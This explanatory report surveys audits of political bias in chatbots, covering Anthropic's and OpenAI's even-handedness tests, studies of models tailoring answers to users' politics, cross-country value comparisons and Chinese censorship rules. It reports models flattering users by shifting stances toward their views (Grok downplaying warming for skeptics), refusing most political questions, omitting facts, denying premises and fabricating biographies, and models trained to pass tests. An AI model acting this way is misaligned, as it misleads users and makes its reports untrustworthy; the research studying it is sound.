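GPT-5's position is also uncertain, because Anthropic ran it without a system prompt, while Claude had its usual one, which tells it to be even-handed. Anthropic included system prompts where companies had published them and acknowledges that they can noticeably affect the results. Not having one may have lowered GPT-5's score, although Gemini came first without one.

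The scores don't show which side a model favors. If the judge preferred one essay in 34 percent of Llama 4's pairs, the model would score 66 percent whether the left-wing essay won nearly all of those pairs or only half. Winning nearly all of them would indicate a political lean, while an even split would indicate inconsistent quality. Anyone with the released code could count the A and B verdicts by side, and an audit that uses this method should report those counts.

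Scores for "opposing perspectives" are hard to interpret. Anthropic treats a higher score as better, but the top of the hedging scale describes an answer so qualified that its position is unclear. Someone who asked for a persuasive essay would probably consider such an answer a failure.

### Meta's figures for Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and attributed this to the text available on the internet. Meta wanted Llama to explain both sides of a contentious issue and to answer without judging the user or favoring some views over others.

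Meta reported that Llama 4 refused to answer on debated topics less than 2 percent of the time, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and that fewer than 1 percent of the test questions produced unequal refusals. It also said that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about as often as Grok and half as often as Llama 3.3.

Anthropic's results for Meta's model look much worse than Meta's own. The model refused 9 percent of the time and gave uneven answers in a third of the pairs. The two companies used different prompts and rules, so Anthropic's figures don't show that Meta's were wrong. But Meta's announcement included neither its prompts nor its scoring method, so outsiders can't find out why the results differ. Grok was also an odd benchmark for a company that wanted to remove bias, because matching a competitor doesn't show how far either model is from neutral.

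### Even-handed on request, one-sided by default

A model can pass Anthropic's test and still give slanted answers to ordinary questions. Each prompt in a pair specifies which side to argue, and the judge compares how well the model argued the two cases. The test therefore doesn't measure which arguments the model chooses to mention when a user asks a neutral question.

A model that writes equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage, and does the same on 99 other issues, would score 100 percent on a test that compares these pairs of essays. The same model could still be heavily one-sided when asked short questions on those issues, such as "Should the minimum wage go up?" With room for only one argument in each answer, it might give the left-wing argument on 80 of the 100 issues. This probably partly explains why GPT-5 could score 89 percent on Anthropic's test while its successor,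 GPT-5.5, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers to Schaul, though the models and prompts also differed.

OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring that decision, since it includes neutral questions and penalizes one-sided coverage. OpenAI found almost no bias on neutral questions. This can't be compared directly with Schaul's apparently conflicting result, because OpenAI tested older models, did not impose Schaul's 30-word limit and used a different judge and rubric.

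The companies' definitions of bias can also produce opposite verdicts. Suppose a model agrees with equal enthusiasm with the user who is angry about racist militarization and the user who is angry about an invasion. Anthropic's judge could well rate the two answers as similarly helpful, while OpenAI's should mark both down for escalation.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argues that OpenAI's paper, read closely, doesn't match the company's framing of objectivity. The criticism is partly justified, because three of the paper's five kinds of bias (invalidation, escalation and personal opinion) concern how ChatGPT addresses the user, and none of the five covers factual errors that favor one side.

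Anthropic's definition has a different problem when one side of a dispute has better evidence. Its judge considers evidence when comparing arguments and accuracy when comparing explanations, so a model that describes the evidence accurately will write a stronger case for that side and lose points. To score well, it would have to weaken the better-supported essay or exaggerate in the other. Anthropic also wants Claude to stay accurate on every topic, but the even-handedness score doesn't show how a model handles conflicts between accuracy and even-handedness.

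Both tests consist of single questions and focus on US politics. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, while Anthropic acknowledges that it did not assess international politics. Anthropic also gave every pair equal weight, so a minor issue counts as much as one that decides elections. Timoneda points out that developers vary the slant of the prompt but not the identity of the user. Neither company's test could therefore have detected the pattern in Timoneda's own experiment, in which Claude took a position on abortion in 35 percent of conversations with strongly conservative users and in almost none with anyone else.

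### When the company's own model is the judge

Both companies used their own models to score the answers. OpenAI's judge, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the two new models that scored best. A judge model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, so some of the 30 percent improvement could come from this bias. During development, OpenAI checked the judge against reference answers that the company had written itself. OpenAI published ten sample questions and a simplified version of the judge's instructions, too little for anyone else to repeat the test.

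Anthropic has better answers to this objection. It released all the prompts and the judge's instructions under an open licence, and its judge ranked two competitors above both Claude models. That ranking is some evidence against crude favoritism, though it can't rule out a weaker form. Anthropic also had GPT-5 score a sample of 250 prompts for each model, and the two judges agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a pair was even-handed. In a similar evaluation, human raters agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time.

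Most pairs are even-handed, though, so much of the 92 percent is chance agreement. Anthropic reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 for this comparison, which implies:

chance agreement = (0.92 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.82

Anthropic calls the judges' agreement moderate and argues that it is fairer to compare it with the figure for humans. But people may disagree about political writing because their own politics differ, and judge models can agree because they share an error, as in PoliticsBench.

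The two judges' scores for the six models also had a correlation of 0.86. With so few models, this high correlation may depend largely on Llama 4, which scored far below the rest. The judges also differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but never did what was asked, or in which one essay was clearly better argued. Claude failed such pairs. Claude's grading seems closer to what a user would care about, but Llama 4's score of 66 percent depends partly on the judge, so its last place is more believable than its exact score.

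### Training to the test, and publishing the results

A company that runs its own test can train its models to pass it. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to train models as well as to test them. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for displaying certain traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Training a model to pass a test is fine if the test measures what users need, but the model may improve only on the kinds of request in the test, which would raise the published score without changing its other answers.

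Anthropic also trains Claude not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". But the test includes requests for persuasive political essays and counts a refusal as a fault, so a model that followed this training a little too strictly could lose points.

Anthropic still runs the test, and in September it published results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3 percent of pairs, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, so the share of uneven pairs fell by about two thirds. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. Anthropic attributes the gain in even-handedness to improvement on requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. In Claude's consumer app, with its usual system prompt, Fable 5.1 performed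 about as well as other recent Claude models.

These figures are not comparable with the 94 and 95 percent from 2025, because those models had a system prompt and Anthropic has since updated the evaluation. The 2026 results also can't show whether Claude became fairer in general or just better at the tested tasks. The prompts have been public since November 2025, so any developer's models may have been trained on them.

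OpenAI's political test is harder to find in its recent releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, lists a single bias evaluation, which checks whether answers change with the user's name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update that covered ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on bias. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), none of the nine chapters before the one on severe risks is about bias. OpenAI may still run the political test internally, since it described the test as a way to track objectivity continually, or it may publish results elsewhere. It has also held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. But a company that decides when to publish can report an improvement and omit a later decline, and outsiders can't tell from system cards without the test whether GPT-5's gains lasted.

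By October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site did not find the number of pairs, the judge or the margin of error for that result. If Anthropic used the same 1,350 pairs, a 99 percent score would mean only 13 or 14 failures per model, too few to show much about which topics or sides a model still treats worse.

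The Stochastic Parrot also wrote 36 prompt pairs of its own and used a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge found Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. A score of 34 is compatible with a true rate from a little over 80 percent to about 99 percent, so the test can't confirm Anthropic's score. It is some evidence that Claude's even-handedness isn't limited to prompts it may have seen in training. An auditor could get a much more precise answer by writing several hundred new pairs, keeping them private, and adding a neutral question on each topic.

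## Varying who asks the question

The developers' tests never vary the person asking, so they miss any tendency of a model to adjust its answers to the user's politics. This tendency could affect even audits that reveal nothing about the user. If a model answers a bare survey question as if a particular kind of person had asked it, part of its measured lean may be an adjustment to that person. Survey researchers have long had a similar problem, because people answer differently depending on who interviews them.

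### Adding one sentence about the asker

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel of the University of Amsterdam, tests this idea on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers collected 30,990 responses to the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew items. They first asked the questions alone. They then repeated the Political Compass, the smaller Pew set and the 500 most partisan items from the larger one, this time opening with a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The questions and answer options stayed the same.

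| Sentence before the question | Share of the 500 items on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing language models | Within 5 points of each model's share with no sentence |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker was conservative, all six models were closer to Republicans on most items. On the Political Compass, five of the six moved right of center, and GPT-4o stayed on the left.

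The models' answers shifted much further for the conservative asker than for the progressive one. Measured by the distance between answer distributions, the average shift was 0.081 to the right and 0.010 to the left, a ratio of about eight. The direction of this asymmetry is well supported, because it appeared in all six models (p = 0.031, the smallest value the test can produce with six), but the ratio depends on how the shift is measured. In the item shares, the shifts were 28 to 62 points to the right and 10 to 17 points to the left, which is closer to three or four to one. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the leftward shift was roughly zero.

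A ceiling could explain much of the asymmetry, because the models start so close to Democrats that they have little room to move further left. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, a model starts at 73.5 percent, with 26.5 points of room above it and 73.5 below. The two shifts are almost equal as shares of the available room. The progressive sentence moves the model up by 15.5 points, or 58 percent of the room above it, and the conservative sentence moves it down by 45 points, or 61 percent of the room below it.

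Törnberg and Schimmel also favor the ceiling explanation over the alternative that training makes models resist conservative cues. They point out that the models furthest left at baseline moved furthest right for a conservative asker (r = 0.80) and moved least for a progressive one. With six models, a correlation of 0.80 just misses the usual 5 percent significance threshold. It also arises partly from arithmetic, since

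shift = position with the sentence − position without it

Suppose two models start at −1.2 and −0.6, and both end up at +0.5 when the asker is conservative. The model that started further left has moved 1.7 points and the other 1.1, even though both now give the same answers.

The same pattern would appear if the models took the sentence as an instruction to write a conservative answer. The correlation fits both readings, although the researchers argue that it counts against this one. They accept that instruction-following almost certainly contributes to the shift.

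### What answer the models expect the asker to want

A follow-up on the 30 most partisan items provides more direct evidence. Before answering, each model had to name the option that "the person asking this question wants to hear". With no information about the asker, the models named the option Democrats favor 75 percent of the time and the one Republicans favor 11 percent of the time. The Democratic figure rose to 87 percent for a progressive asker and fell to 19 percent for a conservative one. In another test, the models described who was probably asking. They described a researcher, pollster or academic 94 percent of the time, and usually cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

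Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits measure an interaction between the model and the person it infers, rather than a fixed property of the model. Two of their results suggest that the inferred person explains only a modest part of the baseline lean. The models placed the likely asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint. The models' distance from Democrats grew by only 0.035 when the asker was "an ordinary American" and 0.032 when the asker was a retiree, compared with 0.469 for a conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly because they assumed the asker was a left-wing academic, changing the asker to an ordinary American should have reduced the lean much more.

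The models might predict that ordinary Americans and retirees want Democratic answers too. Or a model asked what someone wants to hear might name the answer it would give anyway. The follow-up can't rule this out, and Törnberg and Schimmel caution that a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it produces answers.

They also accept that the baseline lean is real. They don't claim that a neutral prompt would remove it, and they doubt that anyone can write a prompt that implies nothing about the asker. But they show that a score from a single prompt that doesn't identify the asker is weak evidence of the answers a conservative user will get.

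### Labels and opinions

Users can reveal their politics by giving themselves a label, such as "conservative Republican", or by stating opinions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, by Li-Ni Fu and colleagues, separates the effects of the two. The researchers had 13 models comment on 450 invented news events. The prompts included a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both or neither. Judge models then placed each comment on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

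All 13 models moved toward the views typical of the user's group, even when the user expressed no opinion. But the models that responded most to group descriptions tended to respond least to stated opinions (ρ = −0.76). Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, shifted 15.8 points further right for right-wing groups than for left-wing ones, yet moved slightly against stated opinions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 4.6 points for groups and 10.3 for opinions. An auditor who used only group descriptions could therefore rank models in nearly the opposite order from one who used only opinions.

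When a prompt contained both a group description and an opinion, the shift was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The group description sometimes overrode the opinion. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-wing position, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B still moved right by almost 7 points. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the model it was writing an analysis for a user with that background, so some of the effect could be ordinary compliance with a request to tailor the answer.

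### Users who reveal their politics in conversation

People rarely start a chat by telling a chatbot which party they support, so Timoneda had scripted users reveal their views gradually. The preregistered experiment covers 7,500 conversations with six systems on abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. Timoneda randomly assigned each user's views, which on abortion ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal in five steps. Each user greeted the system, stated a view over several turns, asked the test question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Another group asked the question without revealing any views.

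Timoneda calls the resulting pattern of behavior a speech regime and writes it as

π(e, s, τ | u, t)

Here *u* is the user's political identity as inferred from the conversation, and *t* is the topic. The regime determines whether the system engages (*e*), what stance it takes (*s*) and what its replies convey when it takes no explicit position (*τ*).

Suppose three assistants each discuss abortion with 100 liberal and 100 conservative users. An auditor scores their answers from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal) and counts refusals as 5.

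| Assistant | Liberal users | Conservative users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuses | Refuses | 5 |
| B | Gets 5: legal with limits | Gets 5: legal with limits | 5 |
| C | Gets 8: legal in nearly all cases | Gets 2: illegal with narrow exceptions | 5 |

Assistant A is an abstainer, B has a fixed position, and C is an engager, which answers most users and adapts to them. Timoneda's other two regimes are the selective abstainer, which answers some groups of users and refuses others, and the conditional engager, which refuses most people but adapts to the few it answers. Both can also average 5, as A, B and C do. A conditional engager would if it refused 80 percent of each group and gave the remaining liberals a 9 and the remaining conservatives a 1.

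The six real systems fell into four of the five regimes on abortion.

| System | Refusals | Average position, strongly conservative users | Average position, strongly liberal users | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 | Engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate, mixed answers | Very few answers | Selective abstainer |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 | Conditional engager |
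| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 | Conditional engager |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 | Conditional engager |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 100% | None | None | Abstainer |

GPT's answers provide a partial check on the eightfold asymmetry. GPT averaged 6.79 when the user had revealed nothing, so it moved 1.6 points toward strong liberals and 2.0 toward strong conservatives. This comparison is rough because the 6.79 covers only first replies, while the other averages include answers given under pressure. The two shifts are still similar in size, and the ceiling explanation would predict a smaller asymmetry here because GPT's baseline on this question was well below the top of the scale.

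Grok gave strong conservatives an answer close to a total abortion ban and strong liberals one slightly on the restrictive side. Timoneda reads Claude's greater willingness to answer strong conservatives as unequal treatment, but the script may have contributed to it. The strongly conservative user calls abortion murder and wants a ban with no exceptions. Claude disagreed in every reply to that statement, arguing for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy.

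The averages for the systems that mostly refused rest on few answers, and the users who got an answer may be unusual. DeepSeek, for example, took a position in about 26 percent of its answers to strong liberals and 16 percent of those to strong conservatives. Timoneda adjusts for this by removing the surplus from the group with more answers:

share removed = (0.26 − 0.16) / 0.26 ≈ 0.4

Removing either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring 40 percent of the answers given to liberals gives the two ends of a range for the true gap between the groups. For DeepSeek, that range is 7.8 to 8.4 points. The method assumes that DeepSeek would have answered the liberal version of any conversation whose conservative version it answered. Grok's and Mistral's gaps remain after the same adjustment, but Claude's does not. If every refusal is instead given the score that most weakens the result, only GPT's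 effect on abortion remains.

Counting only the answers to the test question also misses some accommodation earlier in the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, two judge models scored the replies that systems gave while users were still explaining their views. By the last of these replies, DeepSeek averaged 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals. It then declined to answer most of the direct questions, so an auditor who saved only the final answers would have recorded it as cautious.

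### Topics where accommodation should or should not matter

The pizza conversations show that all six systems can adapt to a user. Every system became more favorable to pineapple when the user liked it, by 1.7 points (Mistral) to 4.3 points (Grok) for each step on a three-step scale. Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a choice, but the result doesn't show that a developer deliberately stopped the systems from adapting on politics. Training for another purpose could have the same effect, and Timoneda acknowledges that the experiment can't identify intent.

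On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave almost identical answers to strong skeptics and to people who accepted the science. All their answers scored close to 10, which represented the scientific consensus. Gemma declined to answer skeptics about half the time but stayed near the consensus when it did answer. Grok averaged 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.78 for strong skeptics. It called warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated in 22 percent of its answers to one skeptical group and 31 percent to the other. A supplementary test on vaccine safety, scored by a single judge, found a similar pattern.

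All six systems condemned Nazism, whether or not the user sympathized with it. A scoring error initially made Grok and Gemma appear to soften under pressure. When pressed on whether Nazism was evil, they often replied only "Yes." The judges saw this answer without the question, and sometimes one scored it 5 and the other 0. When Timoneda rescored these replies in context, the apparent softening disappeared. Auditors should show judges the question as well as the answer.

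A system's way of responding to different users can also change with the topic. Claude refused almost everyone on Catalan independence and favored no group. DeepSeek had mostly refused on abortion, but it answered most users on Catalonia, and its scores ranged from 1.74 for strong unionists to 9.81 for strong supporters of independence.

Accommodation can carry over to subjects on which the user has given no opinion. After the abortion questions, users asked whether people should have free access to guns. Grok took a position in 46 of its answers to strongly anti-abortion users, and 16 of those answers were a bare "Yes". It never gave a bare "Yes" to users who supported abortion rights. No other system's answers on guns followed the user's view on abortion. The effect on Grok's average score was significant when Timoneda combined the two judges' scores, but not when Claude's scores were used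 alone. Claude had given a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" the same score.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda had run the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, so those results can be compared with Grok 4.3's in July. GPT-5.5 scored both sets of answers. Each group's figures are based on 150 answers from each version of Grok.

| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average |
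|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | – | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberals and conservatives but answered liberals more often. Grok 4.3 answered conservatives far more often than Grok 3 had, and no longer gave strong liberals a strongly liberal answer. Moderate liberals got the same average as before, but moderate conservatives got less restrictive answers.

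With refusals scored at 5, the overall average barely changed, from 5.10 to 4.72. Timoneda uses this to argue that a single score can hide a change in behavior, but much of that effect comes from how refusals were scored. Averaging only the answers that took a position gives about 5.7 for Grok 3 and 3.6 for Grok 4.3, which shows a move to the right but not which users were affected.

The comparison was not preregistered, and some averages come from very few answers. Grok 3's average for strong conservatives comes from two. The data also can't show whether xAI intended the change. Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so auditors who want to compare versions have to save their transcripts.

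### How other studies compare

None of the other studies repeats Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment with the same items and sentences, but several support the general finding that models adapt to a user's politics. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had language models play users and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without ever stating their ideology. Both chatbots adjusted their agreement with the user and their confidence in factual claims. *AI Pandering* reports that they moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. This measures how often they moved, not how far, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Timoneda's finding that GPT held firm on climate change and vaccines.

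Research outside the United States has also found this effect. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) describes research at Brazil's State University of Campinas in which all 21 models tested shifted toward the user's bias.

The results of one large study seem to differ. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 150,000 conversations in which simulated users argued with four open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. The models accepted arguments from left-wing users more often than from right-wing ones, even when both defended the same position. By the fifth turn, the models had accepted the argument for a conservative position in 37.0 percent of conversations with left-wing users and 10.8 percent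 of those with radical right-wing users.

Accepting a user's argument differs from moving toward the user. A left-leaning model can accept a progressive argument without changing its view, and it can move a long way toward a conservative user while still rejecting most of what that user says. This distinction resolves only part of the conflict, because Elbouanani and colleagues also looked at cases where the model started on the side opposite the user, and it switched 9.4 percentage points more often for left-wing users than for right-wing ones.

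The arguments themselves may explain more. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is overreaching. Users who take the same position can give different reasons for it, and the models may be more likely to agree with left-wing reasons, which would be a lean in the ordinary sense rather than accommodation.

The researchers also replayed real debates from the website Debate.org, with both participants in the same conversation. The models preferred left-wing participants in 61 percent of eligible comparisons and right-wing ones in 33 percent. A model that only agreed with whoever was speaking would not produce this gap. Models can evidently have a lean of their own and also adapt to the user, and an audit that uses only one kind of asker can't separate the two.

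### A procedure for auditors

An auditor should first ask the question with no information about the user, as a baseline, and then ask it as users from both political sides who express their views equally strongly. At least one other user should be nonpartisan, such as a student doing homework. Models can respond very differently to political labels than to stated opinions, so the auditor should test each political user with both. Törnberg and Schimmel's ordinary American and retiree are also useful because they show whether the baseline answer changes when the user no longer seems likely to be a researcher.

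A multi-turn script is closer to normal use than a one-line introduction, and the auditor should score every reply in it. The topics should include a contested issue, a settled factual question and something trivial. If a model shifts toward the user's view on all three, its political shifts probably reflect a general tendency to agree. If it shifts on the factual question, its answers are also becoming less accurate.

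In an app, earlier conversations can reveal the user's politics to the chatbot before the test begins. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) reports that long-term conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's views. Each asker therefore needs a separate account with no history, unless the auditor wants to test the effect of memory.

The result should be a profile with a row for each asker. For GPT-5.5 on abortion, Timoneda's data give the following.

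| Asker | Took a position | Average position (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing revealed (first reply only) | 98% | 6.79 |
| Strongly conservative | 76% | 4.82 |
| Strongly liberal | 90% | 8.40 |

The top row gives the model's answer when it has no information about the user, and there is no special reason to treat that answer as the model's true position. A profile also needs enough answers in every row. At a refusal rate of 90 percent, 50 conversations with three responses each would leave about 15 positions to average, and these would not be independent. For a system that refuses this often, the auditor should run several hundred conversations per asker or report only how often the system answers each group.

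## Comparing chatbots from different countries and cultures

A left-right scale is of little use for comparing a Chinese chatbot with an American one, because people in the two countries argue about different things. Researchers who compare models across borders have instead used famous political figures, international surveys of values, and questions on subjects that a particular government wants to control.

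### How models describe political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from eight countries without asking any of them for an opinion. It began as a preprint and later appeared in npj Artificial Intelligence, according to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026).

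The researchers chose 3,991 people with some political relevance from a database of historical figures. Each had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). The test has two stages.

1. The researchers make a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden."
2. In a new conversation, they show the same model its own description, attribute it to "someone", and ask what the writer probably thinks of Snowden. The model must choose one of five answers from "very negative" to "very positive".

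The first stage resembles normal use, and the second turns the text into a score from 0 to 1. For example, Claude rated its own description of Snowden, who leaked secret US surveillance files, as neutral, a score of 0.5. Using a new conversation helps because models refused much less often when the text seemed to be someone else's.

The researchers used each model only in the languages it supports, which gave 77 combinations of model and language and 307,307 responses. They discarded about 16 percent of the responses, mostly because the model had refused or described the wrong person. They then used GPT-4 to label each person's politics with 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or involvement in corruption, adapted from research on party manifestos. They averaged the scores for each tag to produce a profile of each combination.

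In a principal component analysis, the method Barmettler used to map Swiss politicians, a single dimension accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation in these profiles. It ran roughly from progressive and pluralist to conservative and nationalist. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were towards the conservative end. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, giving lower ratings to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights.

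The clearest contrast was between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models gave much higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with a few exceptions.

Buyl and colleagues compared how only four Chinese and six American models rated each person, using the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one group's scores tend to rank above the other's. There are 210 ways to choose four models out of ten, so the smallest p-value an exact two-sided test can produce is 2/210, or about 0.0095. With almost 4,000 people to compare, chance alone could produce up to 38 results that extreme, so the result for any single person is weak evidence. The overall pattern is much more convincing, because chance would not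 put mostly dissidents at one end of the list and mostly communist leaders at the other.

The researchers used Welch's t-test to check whether two groups of models differed more on people with a given tag than on everyone else. Google's Gemini favored people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok 1.5 favored those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favorable to disadvantaged groups and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to central planning. Because the tests treat the people, not the models, as the sample, they can establish that two particular models differ across many figures, but not that the companies' next models will.

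One weakness of the design is that the same model writes and rates each description, in the same language. Ratings in Arabic and Chinese were higher on average, which could mean that the descriptions were warmer or that the models gave ordinary descriptions higher ratings in those languages. Buyl and colleagues accept that the scales may not match and focus on the largest relative differences. An auditor could separate the two effects by using one fixed judge model to rerate all the descriptions.

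### Placing a model on a map of values

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries about subjects such as religion, trust, equality and democracy. Its best-known summary is a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression. To place a model on the map, an auditor asks it the same questions, codes the answers as the survey does and applies the weights that researchers calculated from human respondents. The distance to a country is then

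d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

Suppose a model is at (1.8, 0.4), country A at (1.5, 0.2) and country B at (−0.9, −1.1). The model is 0.36 units from A and 3.09 from B, so its answers are much closer to those of an average person in A than in B.

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from international surveys, to compare the distribution of a model's answers with that of people's answers in each country, without using a map. Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI's models on the map in 2024 and found them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. QOSHE's *The 3 AI Problem* (2025), which describes a 2024 paper with this result, adds that GPT's answers emphasized LGBTQ rights, environmental protection and individual autonomy, and differed from opinions common in the Philippines and Nigeria. In a similar study covered by IT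 Brief New Zealand, the psychologist Mohammad Atari and colleagues treated the model as another country and compared it with 94,278 people from 65 nations.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models, so a Chinese model may not be close to China on such a map. A value survey could place a Chinese and an American model side by side even if they gave opposite answers about Tibet, because these surveys measure general attitudes to subjects such as divorce and euthanasia. An auditor who wants to know about a model's loyalty to a government has to ask about that government.

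As on the Political Compass, opposite answers can cancel out. A model that gives Swedish answers on religion and Nigerian answers on family life might appear close to a third country whose answers differ from the model's on both topics. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes repeating the comparison continually, with prompts worded in several ways and from several perspectives. This would reduce some of the instability of questionnaires, but the answers would still be averaged.

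The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks countries by making models choose between thousands of pairs of them. Like other closed questions, these choices don't resemble normal use. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) avoids this problem by analyzing 300,000 real conversations. It reduces the thousands of values that Claude expresses to four axes, such as emotional warmth versus rigor. But only a company with access to its users' conversations can do this, and people who write in different languages may ask for different kinds of help.

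### China's content rules

Chinese developers have a legal reason to control their models' output about the government. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article also prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability.

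*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains how the state enforces these rules. Companies must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. Services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also checks compliance, and after a 2025 campaign it reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive content.

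The rules therefore apply at several stages where a lean can enter, from the training text to the final filter. Even if an auditor could prove that the law caused a particular answer, that proof would not show how the developer had produced it.

### Refusals, omissions and false statements

A model can keep information from a user in several ways, and an audit that counts only refusals will miss most of them.

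| Behavior | Example | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model apologizes and says it can provide only objective information | A count of refusals by topic |
| Omission | Asked about internet censorship, the model says the government manages the internet lawfully and leaves out the Great Firewall | A list of facts that a complete answer must contain |
| Denial of the premise | The model says that no official information identifies the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng as one | Independent evidence about the premise |
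| Fabrication | The model describes Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist | A check of each factual claim |
| Endorsement | The model calls reports of abuses in Xinjiang unfounded | A code for the position taken |

The first four examples come from Pan and Xu, who asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events censored on Chinese social media. They asked each model every question in about 100 separate conversations. A reply counted as "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key parts of a correct answer. For example, a reply about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested.

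| Model, prompted in Chinese | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | About 36% | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

The difference in refusals is large, but the difference in accuracy is less consistent, because Baichuan and ChatGLM were within the range of the GPT models. The accuracy scoring also matched human judgments only 83 percent of the time, so small gaps mean little. A model that often refuses also has fewer chances to be wrong. If Baichuan's 8 percent is a share of all its replies, about a fifth of the answers it did give were inaccurate.

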